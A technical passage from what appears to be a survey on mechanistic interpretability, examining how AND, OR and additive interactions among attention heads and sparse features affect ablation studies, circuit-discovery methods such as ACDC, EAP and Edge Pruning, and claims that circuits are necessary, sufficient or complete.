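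The chain is probably not the only route, because induction head 5.5 still added its 0.369 logits when all four S-inhibition heads and all three name movers were ablated. Chen and colleagues also report direct connections from both S-inhibition and induction heads into a name mover, and classify them as an AND gate. That gate and the disputed one at the induction head are the main candidates for a conjunction between two heads. The better-supported conjunctions are within a single head's attention, where a signal from earlier heads combines with information from the tokens themselves.

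One more run for each earlier head would separate the possibilities: noise the head as before, but hold all four S-inhibition heads at their clean outputs. If 5.5 acts only through the S-inhibition heads (a pure chain), the damage should fall from 1.08 to about zero. If the name movers need 5.5's own signal as well as the S-inhibition heads' output (a conjunction), the damage should stay near 1.08, because 5.5's signal is still missing. A value in between would measure how much of the effect bypasses the S-inhibition heads. If a large part does, the next step is to cut the connections from 5.5 and from the S-inhibition heads into the name movers, separately and together, and record how much the name movers attend to "Mary".

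### Evidence from larger models

Work on larger models has found hints of dependence, but nothing as detailed as the IOI pair tests. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ranks components by how far their activity is synergistic rather than redundant, using statistics from ordinary runs. It then disables attention heads in three open models and experts, which are alternative sub-networks within a layer, in a fourth, DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat. Disabling the most synergistic components first changed the output more than disabling components in random order. Adding noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads also hurt performance more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones.

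These results show that the synergistic heads are important, but they can't show that the heads depend on one another without separate ablations to compare with the joint one.

Jain and colleagues compared joint with separate ablations of heads involved in sycophancy in Gemma-2. Of 96 heads in six layers, 26 disrupted one of three styles of agreement at least 1.5 times as much as the other two, and none was selective for either of those two. The researchers tested pairs of the selective heads using KL divergence, which makes an AND gate harder to detect because ablating even additive heads together tends to increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Shreyas and colleagues found the clearest AND-like result in a model of this size, an interaction of −1.806 in AlphaMed-8B, but it is between a set of heads and a set of MLP neurons, not between two heads.

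Redundancy also makes it hard to find a head-to-head gate in larger models' induction circuits, the natural place to look for one. Wang reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large removes only 3.6% of the copying gain, far less than in GPT-2 small. An experimenter would have to ablate most of the heads in one role to see the other role's dependence on it, and ablating that many makes general damage hard to rule out. In Pythia-2.8B, the group that contains the induction heads has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, which leaves too few others for a matched control.

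## AND and OR relations among sparse features

A single attention head can perform several unrelated functions, and in larger models hundreds of heads may contribute to the same function. Researchers therefore also look for AND and OR gates among sparse features, which are smaller units that usually have a narrower meaning.

### What a sparse feature is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector h as a sum of a few directions:

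h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + error.

Each direction d is a feature, and z is how strongly that feature is active. Most values of z are zero on any one token. To ablate a feature, the experimenter subtracts its term, z × d, and runs the rest of the model.

A transcoder uses the same kind of sum to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features replace the MLP's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Their largest for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

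### How a threshold decides the gate

These transcoder features use an activation function called JumpReLU, which passes on the summed input if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise. Suppose features A and B each send an input of 1 to a third feature.

| Intact | Summed input | Output, threshold 1.5 | Output, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
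| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1.5, removing either input turns the feature off, so A and B form an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, either input alone keeps the feature active at half strength. A and B then form an OR gate only if we measure whether the feature is active. If we measure how active it is, removing A, B or both lowers the activation by 1, 1 or 2 respectively, so the effects are additive. As in the toy transformer, a graded OR gate needs something that saturates, such as a later part of the model that responds fully to an activation of 1.

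The AND and OR cases have identical weights from A and B but different thresholds, so a graph that shows only weights doesn't show which gate is present. The margin is the summed input minus the threshold, and the feature stays active as long as the removed inputs add up to less than the margin. Here the margin is 0.5 for AND and 1.5 for OR. A joint ablation also distinguishes the gates, without requiring the threshold, and it includes indirect effects, such as A changing B.

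### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to build attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its answer on one prompt. An edge's value is the activation of the source feature multiplied by its weight on the receiving feature. To make these contributions add up exactly, the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt and adds the transcoder's errors back in as constants. This leaves the features' own activation functions as the only nonlinearities.

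A graph computed with attention frozen omits some of the best-supported conjunctions. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended there because "Aunt" came just before it. Induction depends on this conjunction, in which the current token matches a record, stored at "Sally", of the token before it.

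The graph also leaves out inactive inputs that would take over if the active ones failed. A dormant feature has an activation of zero, so all its edges are zero too. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that are one ablation away from becoming active. They point to a circuit in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), where features for known people or answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed the suppressed features, which were active only for Batkin.

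The usual follow-up experiments can also miss substitutes. When Ameisen and colleagues change a feature, they keep attention at its original values and don't recompute the MLP outputs within the range of layers they patch, so a backup that works through attention, or through an MLP in that range, can't respond. The graphs still predict many single effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's estimated influence on another feature and the measured effect of ablating it.

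### Changing features in groups

The clearest candidate for a feature-level AND gate comes from addition. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9. Both feed a "lookup" feature for that combination, which promotes answers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues found that inhibiting the features for either digit suppressed the lookup feature and the features downstream of it, but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. When they inhibited the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9.

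The model needs features for specific digit combinations because a feature's input is a sum of one part from each number. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step. A later feature can detect sums ending in 5 by being active for any of the right combinations, such as 6 + 9 or 7 + 8. This is an OR across different problems. On 36 + 59, the 7 + 8 feature is inactive, so it can't serve as a backup for the 6 + 9 feature.

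The inhibition was too strong to prove an AND gate. Ameisen and colleagues set features to the negative of their original values instead of to zero. In the example with inputs of 1 and 1, negating one input changes the sum to 1 − 1 = 0, which silences the receiving feature at a threshold of 0.5 (OR) as well as at 1.5 (AND). Setting each digit's features to zero, separately and together, would distinguish AND from OR.

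These experiments also usually change a whole group of related features at once. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and all promote the letter D, so the researchers treat them as one unit. Inhibiting the unit shows that it matters, but not whether inhibiting one feature would have been enough or whether two had to be inhibited together, and there is little direct evidence on that question.

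### One concept in several features

Large feature dictionaries often split a concept into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

Splitting can turn one necessary feature into an OR gate without any change in the model. Take a concept that contributes 3 to a later feature. If one feature carries the whole contribution, ablating it silences the later feature at any threshold from 0 up to 3. If three features carry 1 each, the result depends on the threshold:

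| Threshold | What keeps the later feature active | What ablating one feature does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Any one of the three | Weakens it |
| 1.5 | Any two of the three | Weakens it |
| 2.5 | All three | Silences it |

In the first two rows, an experimenter who ablates one feature at a time may conclude that the concept doesn't matter much. The gate also depends partly on the dictionary, since even two SAEs of the same design may divide a concept differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study that uses images, allows for this by comparing the ablation of one feature with the ablation of several features from an SAE trained with another random seed.

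Absorption can be mistaken for an OR gate. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained a small SAE on artificial data in which one concept occurred only together with a more general one. The unit for the general concept did not activate when the specific concept was present, and the output of the unit for the specific concept contained both concepts' directions. Either unit can therefore represent the general concept, but only one is active on any given input. Subtracting that unit's output removes the concept because the other unit doesn't activate in response.

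Repeating a feature across layers has less predictable effects. Using transcoders trained separately for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". These features can replace one another if each can also read the name from the residual stream, but they form a serial chain with the AND pattern if each depends entirely on the one before. A cross-layer transcoder merges the seven into features in layer 1. This simplifies the graph but hides which arrangement the model uses.

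### Joint ablation of feature sets

Circuits made of sparse features go back to *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024), but broad measurements of how the features combine are more recent. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and token position and removed 384 random subsets of them, keeping the rest of the activation, including the SAE's error, fixed. They then fitted an additive model of single-feature effects and measured how much of the output variation it left unexplained on held-out subsets.

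At the main layer tested in each of three models, the median of this residual across prompts ranged from 1.5% for IOI in Mistral-7B to 8.2% for choosing pronouns in Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, an ideal two-feature AND or OR gate would leave 33% unexplained if nothing else affected the output. A gate that caused a tenth of the variation, with the rest additive, would leave 3.3%. The results therefore rule out a response dominated by one such gate on a typical prompt, but not a gate with a modest effect among mostly additive features.

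The residual was usually much larger in early layers, as these results show:

| Model and task | Layers | Residual, early to late | Share of residual explained by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying | 4 to 10 | 29.8% to 1.3% | 34% to 95% |
| Gemma-3 4B, IOI | 9 to 29 | 22.6% to 7.3% | 56% to 84% |
| Mistral-7B, IOI | 8 to 24 | 12.7% to 1.5% | 34% to 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 8 to 27 | 21.5% to 17.7% | 53% to 78% |

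The residual probably falls with depth in part because an early change passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. Ma and colleagues repeated the test with other directions spanning the same space as the 16 features, and the residual also fell with depth in eight of nine comparisons. But the SAE's features had a smaller residual than these alternatives in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the residual was 2.2% with the SAE's features and 12.0% with the alternatives. The same activations can therefore appear nearly additive or strongly interacting, depending on which directions the experimenter chooses.

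Adding pair terms improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 for the additive model to 0.996. Pair terms helped more in a separate experiment, where the correlation rose from 0.587 to 0.779. That experiment added 16 steering directions to different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Both experiments show that features interact, but the residual uses squared interactions, so it can't distinguish AND from OR.

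*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a larger drop after ablating features that seemed important for learning a task from examples in the prompt. Ablating nine of them together reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. The set clearly matters, but identifying an AND or OR gate would require comparing this joint result with separate ablations.

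More direct comparisons of single and joint ablations come from work outside language. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tests a model of gene activity in cells. In 20 pairs of features from shared biological pathways, ablating both features consistently had a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The paper calls this redundancy, but in the damage form the interaction is negative, which is the sign of an AND gate. A negative interaction could also arise from a serial chain or from two features that disrupt the same later features. None of these results shows that one feature can replace another.

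### Reconstruction error as a rival explanation

The error term can create or hide a gate because it may carry part of the same signal as the features. In the earlier example, A and B each contribute 1 and the threshold is 1.5, so they form an AND gate. If the error contributes another 1 and the experimenter keeps it, removing only A or only B leaves a sum of 2, and the receiving feature stays active. Removing both leaves 1, and the feature becomes inactive. A and B now look like an OR gate, although their weights and the threshold haven't changed. Removing the error makes them an AND gate again.

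Holding the error fixed can also make the model appear to have a backup that it wouldn't have if the error could change. This happens when the ablated feature is in an earlier layer than the error and the error depends partly on it, because the error's stored value still contains the feature's signal.

The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues also could not trace the source of the model's refusal when it was given a disguised request for malware, because nearly all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes.

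SAEs with better reconstruction don't necessarily have more additive features. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B and measured how often the additive model predicted the wrong direction of change. The rate of these mistakes barely correlated with reconstruction error (−0.11 to −0.01 across three tasks) but correlated more clearly with the interaction residual (0.27 to 0.43). An experimenter can check a suspected gate by repeating the four-run test with the reconstruction error kept and removed, and with an SAE of another size.

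The output measure can also produce an interaction that looks like a gate between features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divided the contribution of each of 50 features into two parts, one along the main direction of variation in the activations and one at right angles to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the parts separately raised the loss by 0.138 and 0.589 nats, summed over the features. Removing both raised it by 0.825 nats, which is 0.098 more than the sum of the separate effects. In Pythia-6.9B, the separate effects were 0.686 and 1.545 nats and the joint effect was 1.992, which is 0.239 less than their sum. Each difference is about 12% of the joint effect. Neither is evidence of a gate between features, because the two parts belong to the same feature. The paper notes that the loss is nonlinear, so the separate effects need not add up to the joint effect.

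### Removing interaction terms from activations

A model can also represent a combination of inputs without any known gate between components. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied this with prompts that give the start and end dates of an event, such as January 13 and March 13, and have the model complete a second period of the same length that starts on May 13. If the three given months are A, B and C, the model has to compute C + (B − A), which is July in this example.

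They ran every combination of three months in ten versions of the prompt and divided the last token's activation at each layer into additive and interaction terms. The AB term, for example, is

h_AB = (average activation for that A and B, over all C) − overall mean − h_A − h_B,

where h_A and h_B are the separate effects of the first and second months. The ABC term is whatever remains after subtracting the mean, the single terms and the three pair terms.

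The researchers then subtracted one interaction term at a time, at one layer, and let the model continue. Llama-3.1-8B normally ranks the right month among its top three answers 85.4% of the time. Removing the AB term sharply reduced this rate around layers 15 to 17, and removing the ABC term did so from about layer 18. Removing BC or CA barely changed it. The same order appeared in the other six models tested, and with weekdays and musical notes.

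Keeping only the mean and the AB interaction term preserved performance in the middle layers. In later layers, keeping only the mean and the ABC term was enough, and even improved on the unmodified model. The BC and CA terms were not enough, although they had a similarly regular structure, with months the same distance apart producing similar vectors. That structure also appeared in control prompts that only listed months. An activation can therefore contain a combination that the model doesn't use for the task.

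An interaction term, which is different from a sparse feature, shows only that an activation depends on two inputs, here the prompt words A and B, in a way that isn't additive. An AND gate between components, by contrast, describes what happens when an experimenter removes those components. If A and B were yes-or-no inputs, for example, a feature computing A AND B and one computing A OR B would both have an AB term, with opposite signs. A single feature could also carry the whole term, in which case ablating that feature alone would reveal its importance.

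When Arora and colleagues removed the AB term at layer 15, the ABC term no longer rose sharply at layer 18 and stayed much weaker in later layers. The ABC term therefore depends on the AB term, as in a serial chain, but the experiment doesn't identify the heads or features that produce either one. To find an AND gate behind the AB term, an experimenter would have to ablate the components that bring the first and second months to the last token, separately and together, and measure how much of the term remains at layer 15.

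## What gates imply for circuit discovery and for claims about circuits

Researchers now usually find a circuit by running a program that tests the edges between components and keeps the ones that matter, rather than tracing it by hand as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Most of these programs rely on noising, which makes OR gates hard to find. Chen and colleagues show how three of them handle the OR gate in their toy transformer, where two heads each contribute 1 to a sum, x, and the receiving unit outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

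### Three discovery methods on one OR gate

ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) is a greedy search that starts with the full model and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it swaps the clean activation for the corrupted one and measures how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. On the OR gate, corrupting the first edge lowers x from 2 to 1. The output stays at 1, so ACDC discards the edge. Corrupting the second edge then lowers both x and the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. Searching in the opposite order would keep the first edge instead.

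Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the gradient of the output at the clean values. The OR unit is flat at x = 2, so both of its edges score zero. The AND unit, ReLU(x − 1), has a gradient of 1 there, so EAP finds both of its inputs. In a real model, where saturation is rarely complete, the inputs of an OR gate would get low scores instead of zeros.

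*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that learns which edges to keep. Each edge has a mask, z, between 0 and 1, and the receiving component receives z × clean + (1 − z) × corrupted. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty limits how many masks are above zero. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, which removes or keeps the edge. When two edges feed an OR gate, one edge at full strength already gives the right output, so keeping the other would only add to the penalty. Two edges at half strength would also give the right output, but the penalty counts both. Training therefore tends to keep one edge, and the masks' starting values determine which.

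Under denoising, the results reverse. All three methods find both inputs of the OR gate, but on the AND gate, ACDC and Edge Pruning find one input and EAP finds neither.

Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning matched the next-best method's faithfulness on IOI with 2.65 times fewer edges. Better optimisation may explain the difference, but a method can also use fewer edges by dropping spare branches of OR gates, and we can't distinguish the two explanations from a faithfulness score.

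### The smallest faithful circuit and the smallest complete one

Chen and colleagues work out which edges a circuit needs for faithfulness and which it needs for completeness. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of each AND gate, every additive edge and one edge from each OR gate. They judge completeness by how much removing the circuit damages the model. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every edge of each OR gate, every additive edge and one edge from each AND gate.

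Their example has two gates, B₁ = A₁ AND A₂ and B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and the output is B₁ + B₂. The intact model outputs 2.

| Edges into B₁ and B₂ that the circuit includes | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the model without those edges |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0 |
| All except the one from A₄ | 2 | 1 |
| All except the one from A₂ | 1 | 0 |

Leaving out A₄ does not reduce the circuit's faithfulness, but half of the output remains when the experimenter removes the circuit. Leaving out A₂ instead means that removing the circuit eliminates the output, but the circuit alone produces only half of it.

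The completeness result applies to each gate separately, with the connection from its receiver to the output left in place. The removal test is much easier to pass in a whole circuit. Cutting the two edges from B₁ and B₂ to the output also reduces the output to 0, so those two edges would count as a complete circuit even though they leave out all four A components. Any other bottleneck near the output would also pass.

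Wang and colleagues' original test, which removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, doesn't have this problem. The circuit that lacks A₂ gives 1 even before the test removes anything, while the model gives 2. The circuit that lacks A₄ gives 1 when the test removes A₃ from both, while the model still gives 2. Only the circuit with all its edges passes every version of the test.

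Chen and colleagues prefer the removal test because the original requires sampling many sets of components. For ACDC circuits, the original score averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 1.6 when they sampled five sets, and 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 when they sampled thirty. The removal score was more repeatable, with a standard deviation of 0.13, but the removal test can still give a bottleneck a passing score.

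### Sorting edges into gates

Since noising finds AND gates and denoising finds OR gates, Chen and colleagues run each discovery method in both directions and compare the two circuits. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do.

They also build a single circuit from both directions. For ACDC, they add the two increases in KL divergence before applying the threshold, and for EAP they add the two gradient scores. For Edge Pruning, they train two sets of masks separately, because training them together produced conflicting gradients, and then average them. Using both directions at most doubles the running time.

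To check the labels, they removed either one or two edges with the same label from the same receiver in GPT-2 small on IOI, repeating this 30 times for each receiver. They list the effect that remains after each removal. Converted to damage in KL divergence, their detailed results are:

| Label | Remove one edge | Remove the other | Remove both | Pairwise interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 | −0.44 |
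| OR | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | +0.26 |
| Additive | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

These are close to ideal gates. But the single removals are weak evidence, because the method already noised edges one at a time to choose the labels. An edge gets the OR label only if noising missed it, so removing it alone should have little effect. The joint removals provide most of the new information, particularly the 0.28 for OR edges, since removing two irrelevant edges would have given about zero.

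The combined circuits are also more complete. The table shows how often GPT-2 small still gave the right IOI answer after a 1,000-edge circuit was removed, so lower values are better.

| Method | Noising | Denoising | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement comes from denoising alone, because the denoising search and the removal test put the model in the same state, with the circuit corrupted and everything else clean. The search looks for edges that preserve the corrupted answer in that state. The combined method therefore optimises for something very close to the removal test, so passing the test is only modest evidence that the extra edges belong to OR gates.

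In the preprint version of the paper, Chen and colleagues concede that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than existing ones, which makes it hard to show that they are better. The exception is EAP, whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful than its noising circuits. The theory predicts this, because a method that discards both branches of an OR gate loses the gate's whole contribution.

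### Variation between runs

If a search picks one branch of each OR gate arbitrarily, repeated searches should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of a pair. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, combining noising and denoising reduced the average count by 21.8 for ACDC, 4.7 for EAP and 89.6 for Edge Pruning. The small reduction for EAP fits the explanation, because EAP drops both branches rather than picking one.

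Suppose each run picks one branch of a two-way OR gate at random. Two runs then pick different branches half the time. Each mismatch adds two edges to the count, so each gate adds one edge on average. The reduction for Edge Pruning would correspond to about 90 such gates.

However, averaging two sets of masks makes the outcome steadier even if the model has no OR gates. Averaging the masks from two noising runs would show how much of the reduction in variation comes from averaging alone. Chen and colleagues also list only the reductions, not the original counts, so it's unclear how much variation remains.

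### How far to trust the labels

ACDC and Edge Pruning mislabel some edges even in ideal gates. Under noising, ACDC keeps one edge of a two-way OR gate, and under denoising it keeps both. The edge kept in both cases is labeled additive, although it belongs to the same OR gate as its partner. One edge of every two-way AND gate is mislabeled in the same way, and Edge Pruning makes the same errors. EAP finds the fewest edges under noising alone, but it is the only method that labels every edge in the toy gates correctly, because it misses either both edges of a gate or neither.

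The labels also depend on the threshold. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.12 under noising and 0.09 under denoising. It counts as AND with a threshold of 0.10 but as additive with a threshold of 0.08. Measuring the interaction would give a difference of 0.03 at either threshold.

The sizes of the two circuits also affect the labels. If noising returns 100 edges and denoising returns 60, at least 40 edges get the AND label regardless of how the model works. Chen and colleagues recognise this and use circuits of about equal size. But equal circuit sizes also make the AND and OR classes equal in size, because each class is what remains of one circuit after removing the edges the two circuits share. Comparing the number of AND and OR edges therefore can't show which gate is more common in the model.

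To choose the sizes, they held a noising circuit at 100 edges, varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges, and scored the labels by comparing the effect of removing one edge with the effect of removing two. Nearly equal sizes gave the best scores. The property they use to validate the labels therefore also helped to set them.

Validation by KL divergence adds another difficulty because KL tends to make additive logit effects look like an OR gate. Edges with additive logit effects should therefore have a clearly positive interaction in KL. The measured interaction is only +0.03, which suggests that the two edges either change different parts of the output or partly overlap.

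The reported proportions of gates vary with the discovery method. In IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, Edge Pruning finds 605 additive edges, while the largest class under ACDC has 429 edges. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Edge Pruning's masks, which reward the effect of each edge and so favour additive edges over edges that share one gate's effect. They also find that additive gates contribute the most to the output, while AND and OR gates contribute similar, smaller amounts. This comparison is uncertain because the additive class includes mislabelled AND and OR edges.

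The OR labels fit the known roles of the heads. In the ACDC circuit for IOI, OR gates almost always join edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates usually join different functions. But as whole components, the induction heads don't behave like an OR gate. In the three-name test by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising head 5.5 alone caused a loss of 1.08 logits, so the other induction heads evidently could not replace it. An OR gate at one receiver could still exist if 5.5 also acted by other routes, or if the three-name prompts removed signals that Chen and colleagues left in place by changing only the second "John", to a name such as "Alice".

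Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't identify an exclusive-or gate. It would also give the additive label to a suppressor head that lowers the right answer's score by the same amount in both directions, as if the head were helping.

### Several circuits for one task

An OR gate can join whole circuits as well as single edges. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) learns a gate for each attention head and sorts heads by whether they help with a task, interfere with it or are irrelevant to it. It reports that models contain several circuits that share few heads, each sufficient for the same task. A head's role therefore depends on which other heads are active.

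Suppose that {A,B} and {A,C} are the only minimal sets of components sufficient for a task. Ablating A destroys the behaviour because both circuits need it, while B and C can substitute for each other. Comparing many circuits can therefore separate indispensable components from replaceable ones. However, a component may appear in every circuit found only because the search missed one that doesn't need it.

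Non-unique circuits also make it harder to compare tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for circuits in CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, on a logic task presented with either instructions or worked examples. Each circuit used about 0.04% of the model's 3.88 million edges. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each performed well on the other's prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both. *Causal Head Gating* finds instead that following instructions and learning from examples rely on separable sets of heads.

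The models, tasks and units differ, so both results may be right. But the overlap between two tasks is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between repeated searches on the same task. If repeated searches shared only 60% of their edges, 62.7% across tasks would be as high as anyone could expect, while if they shared 95%, it would point to real differences. *Causal Head Gating* has stronger evidence than overlap, because its selective gating suppressed one ability without disrupting the other.

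### "This head is not involved"

Researchers usually claim that a head plays no role in a behavior after ablating it and seeing no change. But ablating a head in an OR gate also produces no change whenever another member of the gate is intact. Mueller considers preemption the easier case, because an experimenter can ablate the heads already found and look for new effects. With overdetermination, the experimenter has no such starting point and may need to search over sets of components.

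Mueller writes that in preemption, a simple ablation reveals the head that normally acts and misses only its backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensates fully, the ablation reveals neither head. Gong and colleagues point out that self-repair hides the main heads too, as it largely does for the name movers in GPT-2 small.

To support the claim that a head plays no role, an experimenter needs a null result in at least three tests: ablating the head in the intact model, ablating it after removing the heads it might back up, and restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising). Backup head 9.0 has almost no effect in either ablation test, but it ranks among the top twelve of 144 heads under denoising, so it can move the answer in the right direction when the rest of the model can't. Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if either removing or adding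 its activation changes the behaviour.

The prompts also need to vary. In an example from Mueller, one component detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both help a third predict country names. On a narrow set of questions, either detector may be enough, so each seems unimportant. Questions that contain only one kind of term would show that both matter.

Mueller argues that single ablations don't miss components at random, which matters for researchers who might accept a few misses to keep the search practical. Some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, and single ablations would consistently miss the components behind them.

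### "This head is necessary"

If ablating a head lowers performance, the head was necessary in that state of the model. A head's direct contribution to the logits is weaker evidence of necessity. By that measure, GPT-2 small's name movers seem to account for nearly all of the behaviour, yet most of it remains without them. Any experiment that holds the remaining heads at their original outputs will overstate necessity in the same way.

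An exclusive-or gate can also mislead. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, for example, two signals cancel each other, and each is necessary only while the other is present.

Claiming that a head is necessary requires an ablation that lets everything downstream recompute, repeated with several replacement values and in combination with other heads. Showing that a head is necessary still doesn't show that the model performs the task there, because every member of an AND gate is necessary.

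### "This circuit is sufficient"

If a circuit contains only half of an AND gate, a faithfulness test should show that something is missing, as long as the ablation actually removes the other half.

Suppose the output is A AND B, the circuit contains only A, and the corrupted prompt changes A but not B. Replacing B with its corrupted value then leaves B unchanged, so the circuit outputs 1 and looks sufficient, even though the output still depends on B, which is outside the circuit. Setting B to zero would reduce the output to 0.

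Mean ablation can hide a partner in the same way, because it preserves whatever is constant across the reference prompts. The IOI circuit's score drops from 87% under mean ablation to about 60% when Vaidvanathan and colleagues use values from individual three-name prompts instead. They ablated only attention heads, so the results can show at most that the 26 heads are sufficient when every MLP layer is still running.

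Vaidvanathan and colleagues also point out that the loss in such a test is a joint damage. It therefore includes all the interactions among the 118 heads outside the circuit, and it may be low because large terms cancel. For example, omitting both a helpful head and a suppressor could leave the average logit difference unchanged. Comparing the circuit with the model on each prompt, and across the whole output distribution, would make this easier to detect. To support the claim, the circuit should pass the test with several kinds of replacement value that together change every signal the task uses.

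### "This circuit is complete"

This claim is false if any OR gate has a branch outside the circuit, no matter how faithful the circuit is. The removal test relies on the assumption that a larger drop in performance means a more complete circuit.

The IOI circuit shows why that assumption can fail. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating its 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, so on this measure the circuit would be 129% complete. Ablating every head leaves the model with almost no preference between the names, whereas ablating only the circuit takes the difference to about −1.2, because the other heads then push towards the wrong name. This push makes the circuit look more complete on the removal score, although it comes from heads outside the circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues made a related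 observation in 2024 when cutting edges instead of heads.

A removal score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for removing everything. It also helps to check whether the output has lost the task information or has moved towards a particular wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues' original test is better, especially when the experimenter searches for the sets whose removal makes the circuit and the model differ most. Conditional co-ablation can suggest what is missing from a circuit. When Gong and colleagues added the heads it selected to an incomplete IOI circuit, the circuit's incompleteness score fell from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half of the gap remained. If the experimenter finds no further gap, this supports completeness only for the type of component, the prompts and the sets they tried.

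### "Removing this component removes the behaviour"

This claim matters most when someone wants to change a model. Chen and colleagues tested it by finding and removing the circuit that produced a dataset of harmful answers. Accuracy at reproducing the answers fell from 92.7% to 29.2% with EAP, 31.4% with Edge Pruning and 13.2% with their combined method. The result fits the idea that noising leaves spare branches behind. But they call it a toy task and report no results for ordinary questions or for removing random edges, so some of the fall may be general damage to the model.

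Removed behaviour can return through an OR gate if the backup doesn't work on the test prompts but does on others. With an AND gate, cutting one input stops the behaviour but leaves the other inputs and the receiver in place, so any new source of the missing signal could restore it. The smallest complete circuit needs only one edge from each AND gate, so removing that circuit may leave most of the mechanism intact.

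Testing the claim therefore requires trying new prompts, especially ones that lead to the same behaviour by another route, and checking that unrelated abilities remain intact. Mueller suggests that missed causes may partly explain why the components that matter most in patching experiments are not always the best places to edit a model.

### Whether a dormant backup belongs in the explanation

One objection to this demand for completeness is that a dormant backup doesn't cause anything in the intact model. If the question is why GPT-2 small answered a particular prompt with "Mary", a head that contributed nothing isn't part of the answer. Similarly, if one rock breaks a bottle before another arrives, the late rock didn't break it. Listing every component that could have helped would make the explanation longer without making it more accurate about what happened.

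The objection is sound for claims about what happened on particular prompts. Gong and colleagues accept that a circuit can faithfully explain the intact model, but note that it may be incomplete under the intervention used to test it. If the circuit contained only the three name movers, we would expect ablating them to remove most of the logit difference, but it removes only about 11%. Anyone who wants to predict the effects of ablation, pruning or editing has to know about the backup heads. Much of the evidence for circuits also comes from ablation, so a researcher who ignores self-repair may misread that evidence.

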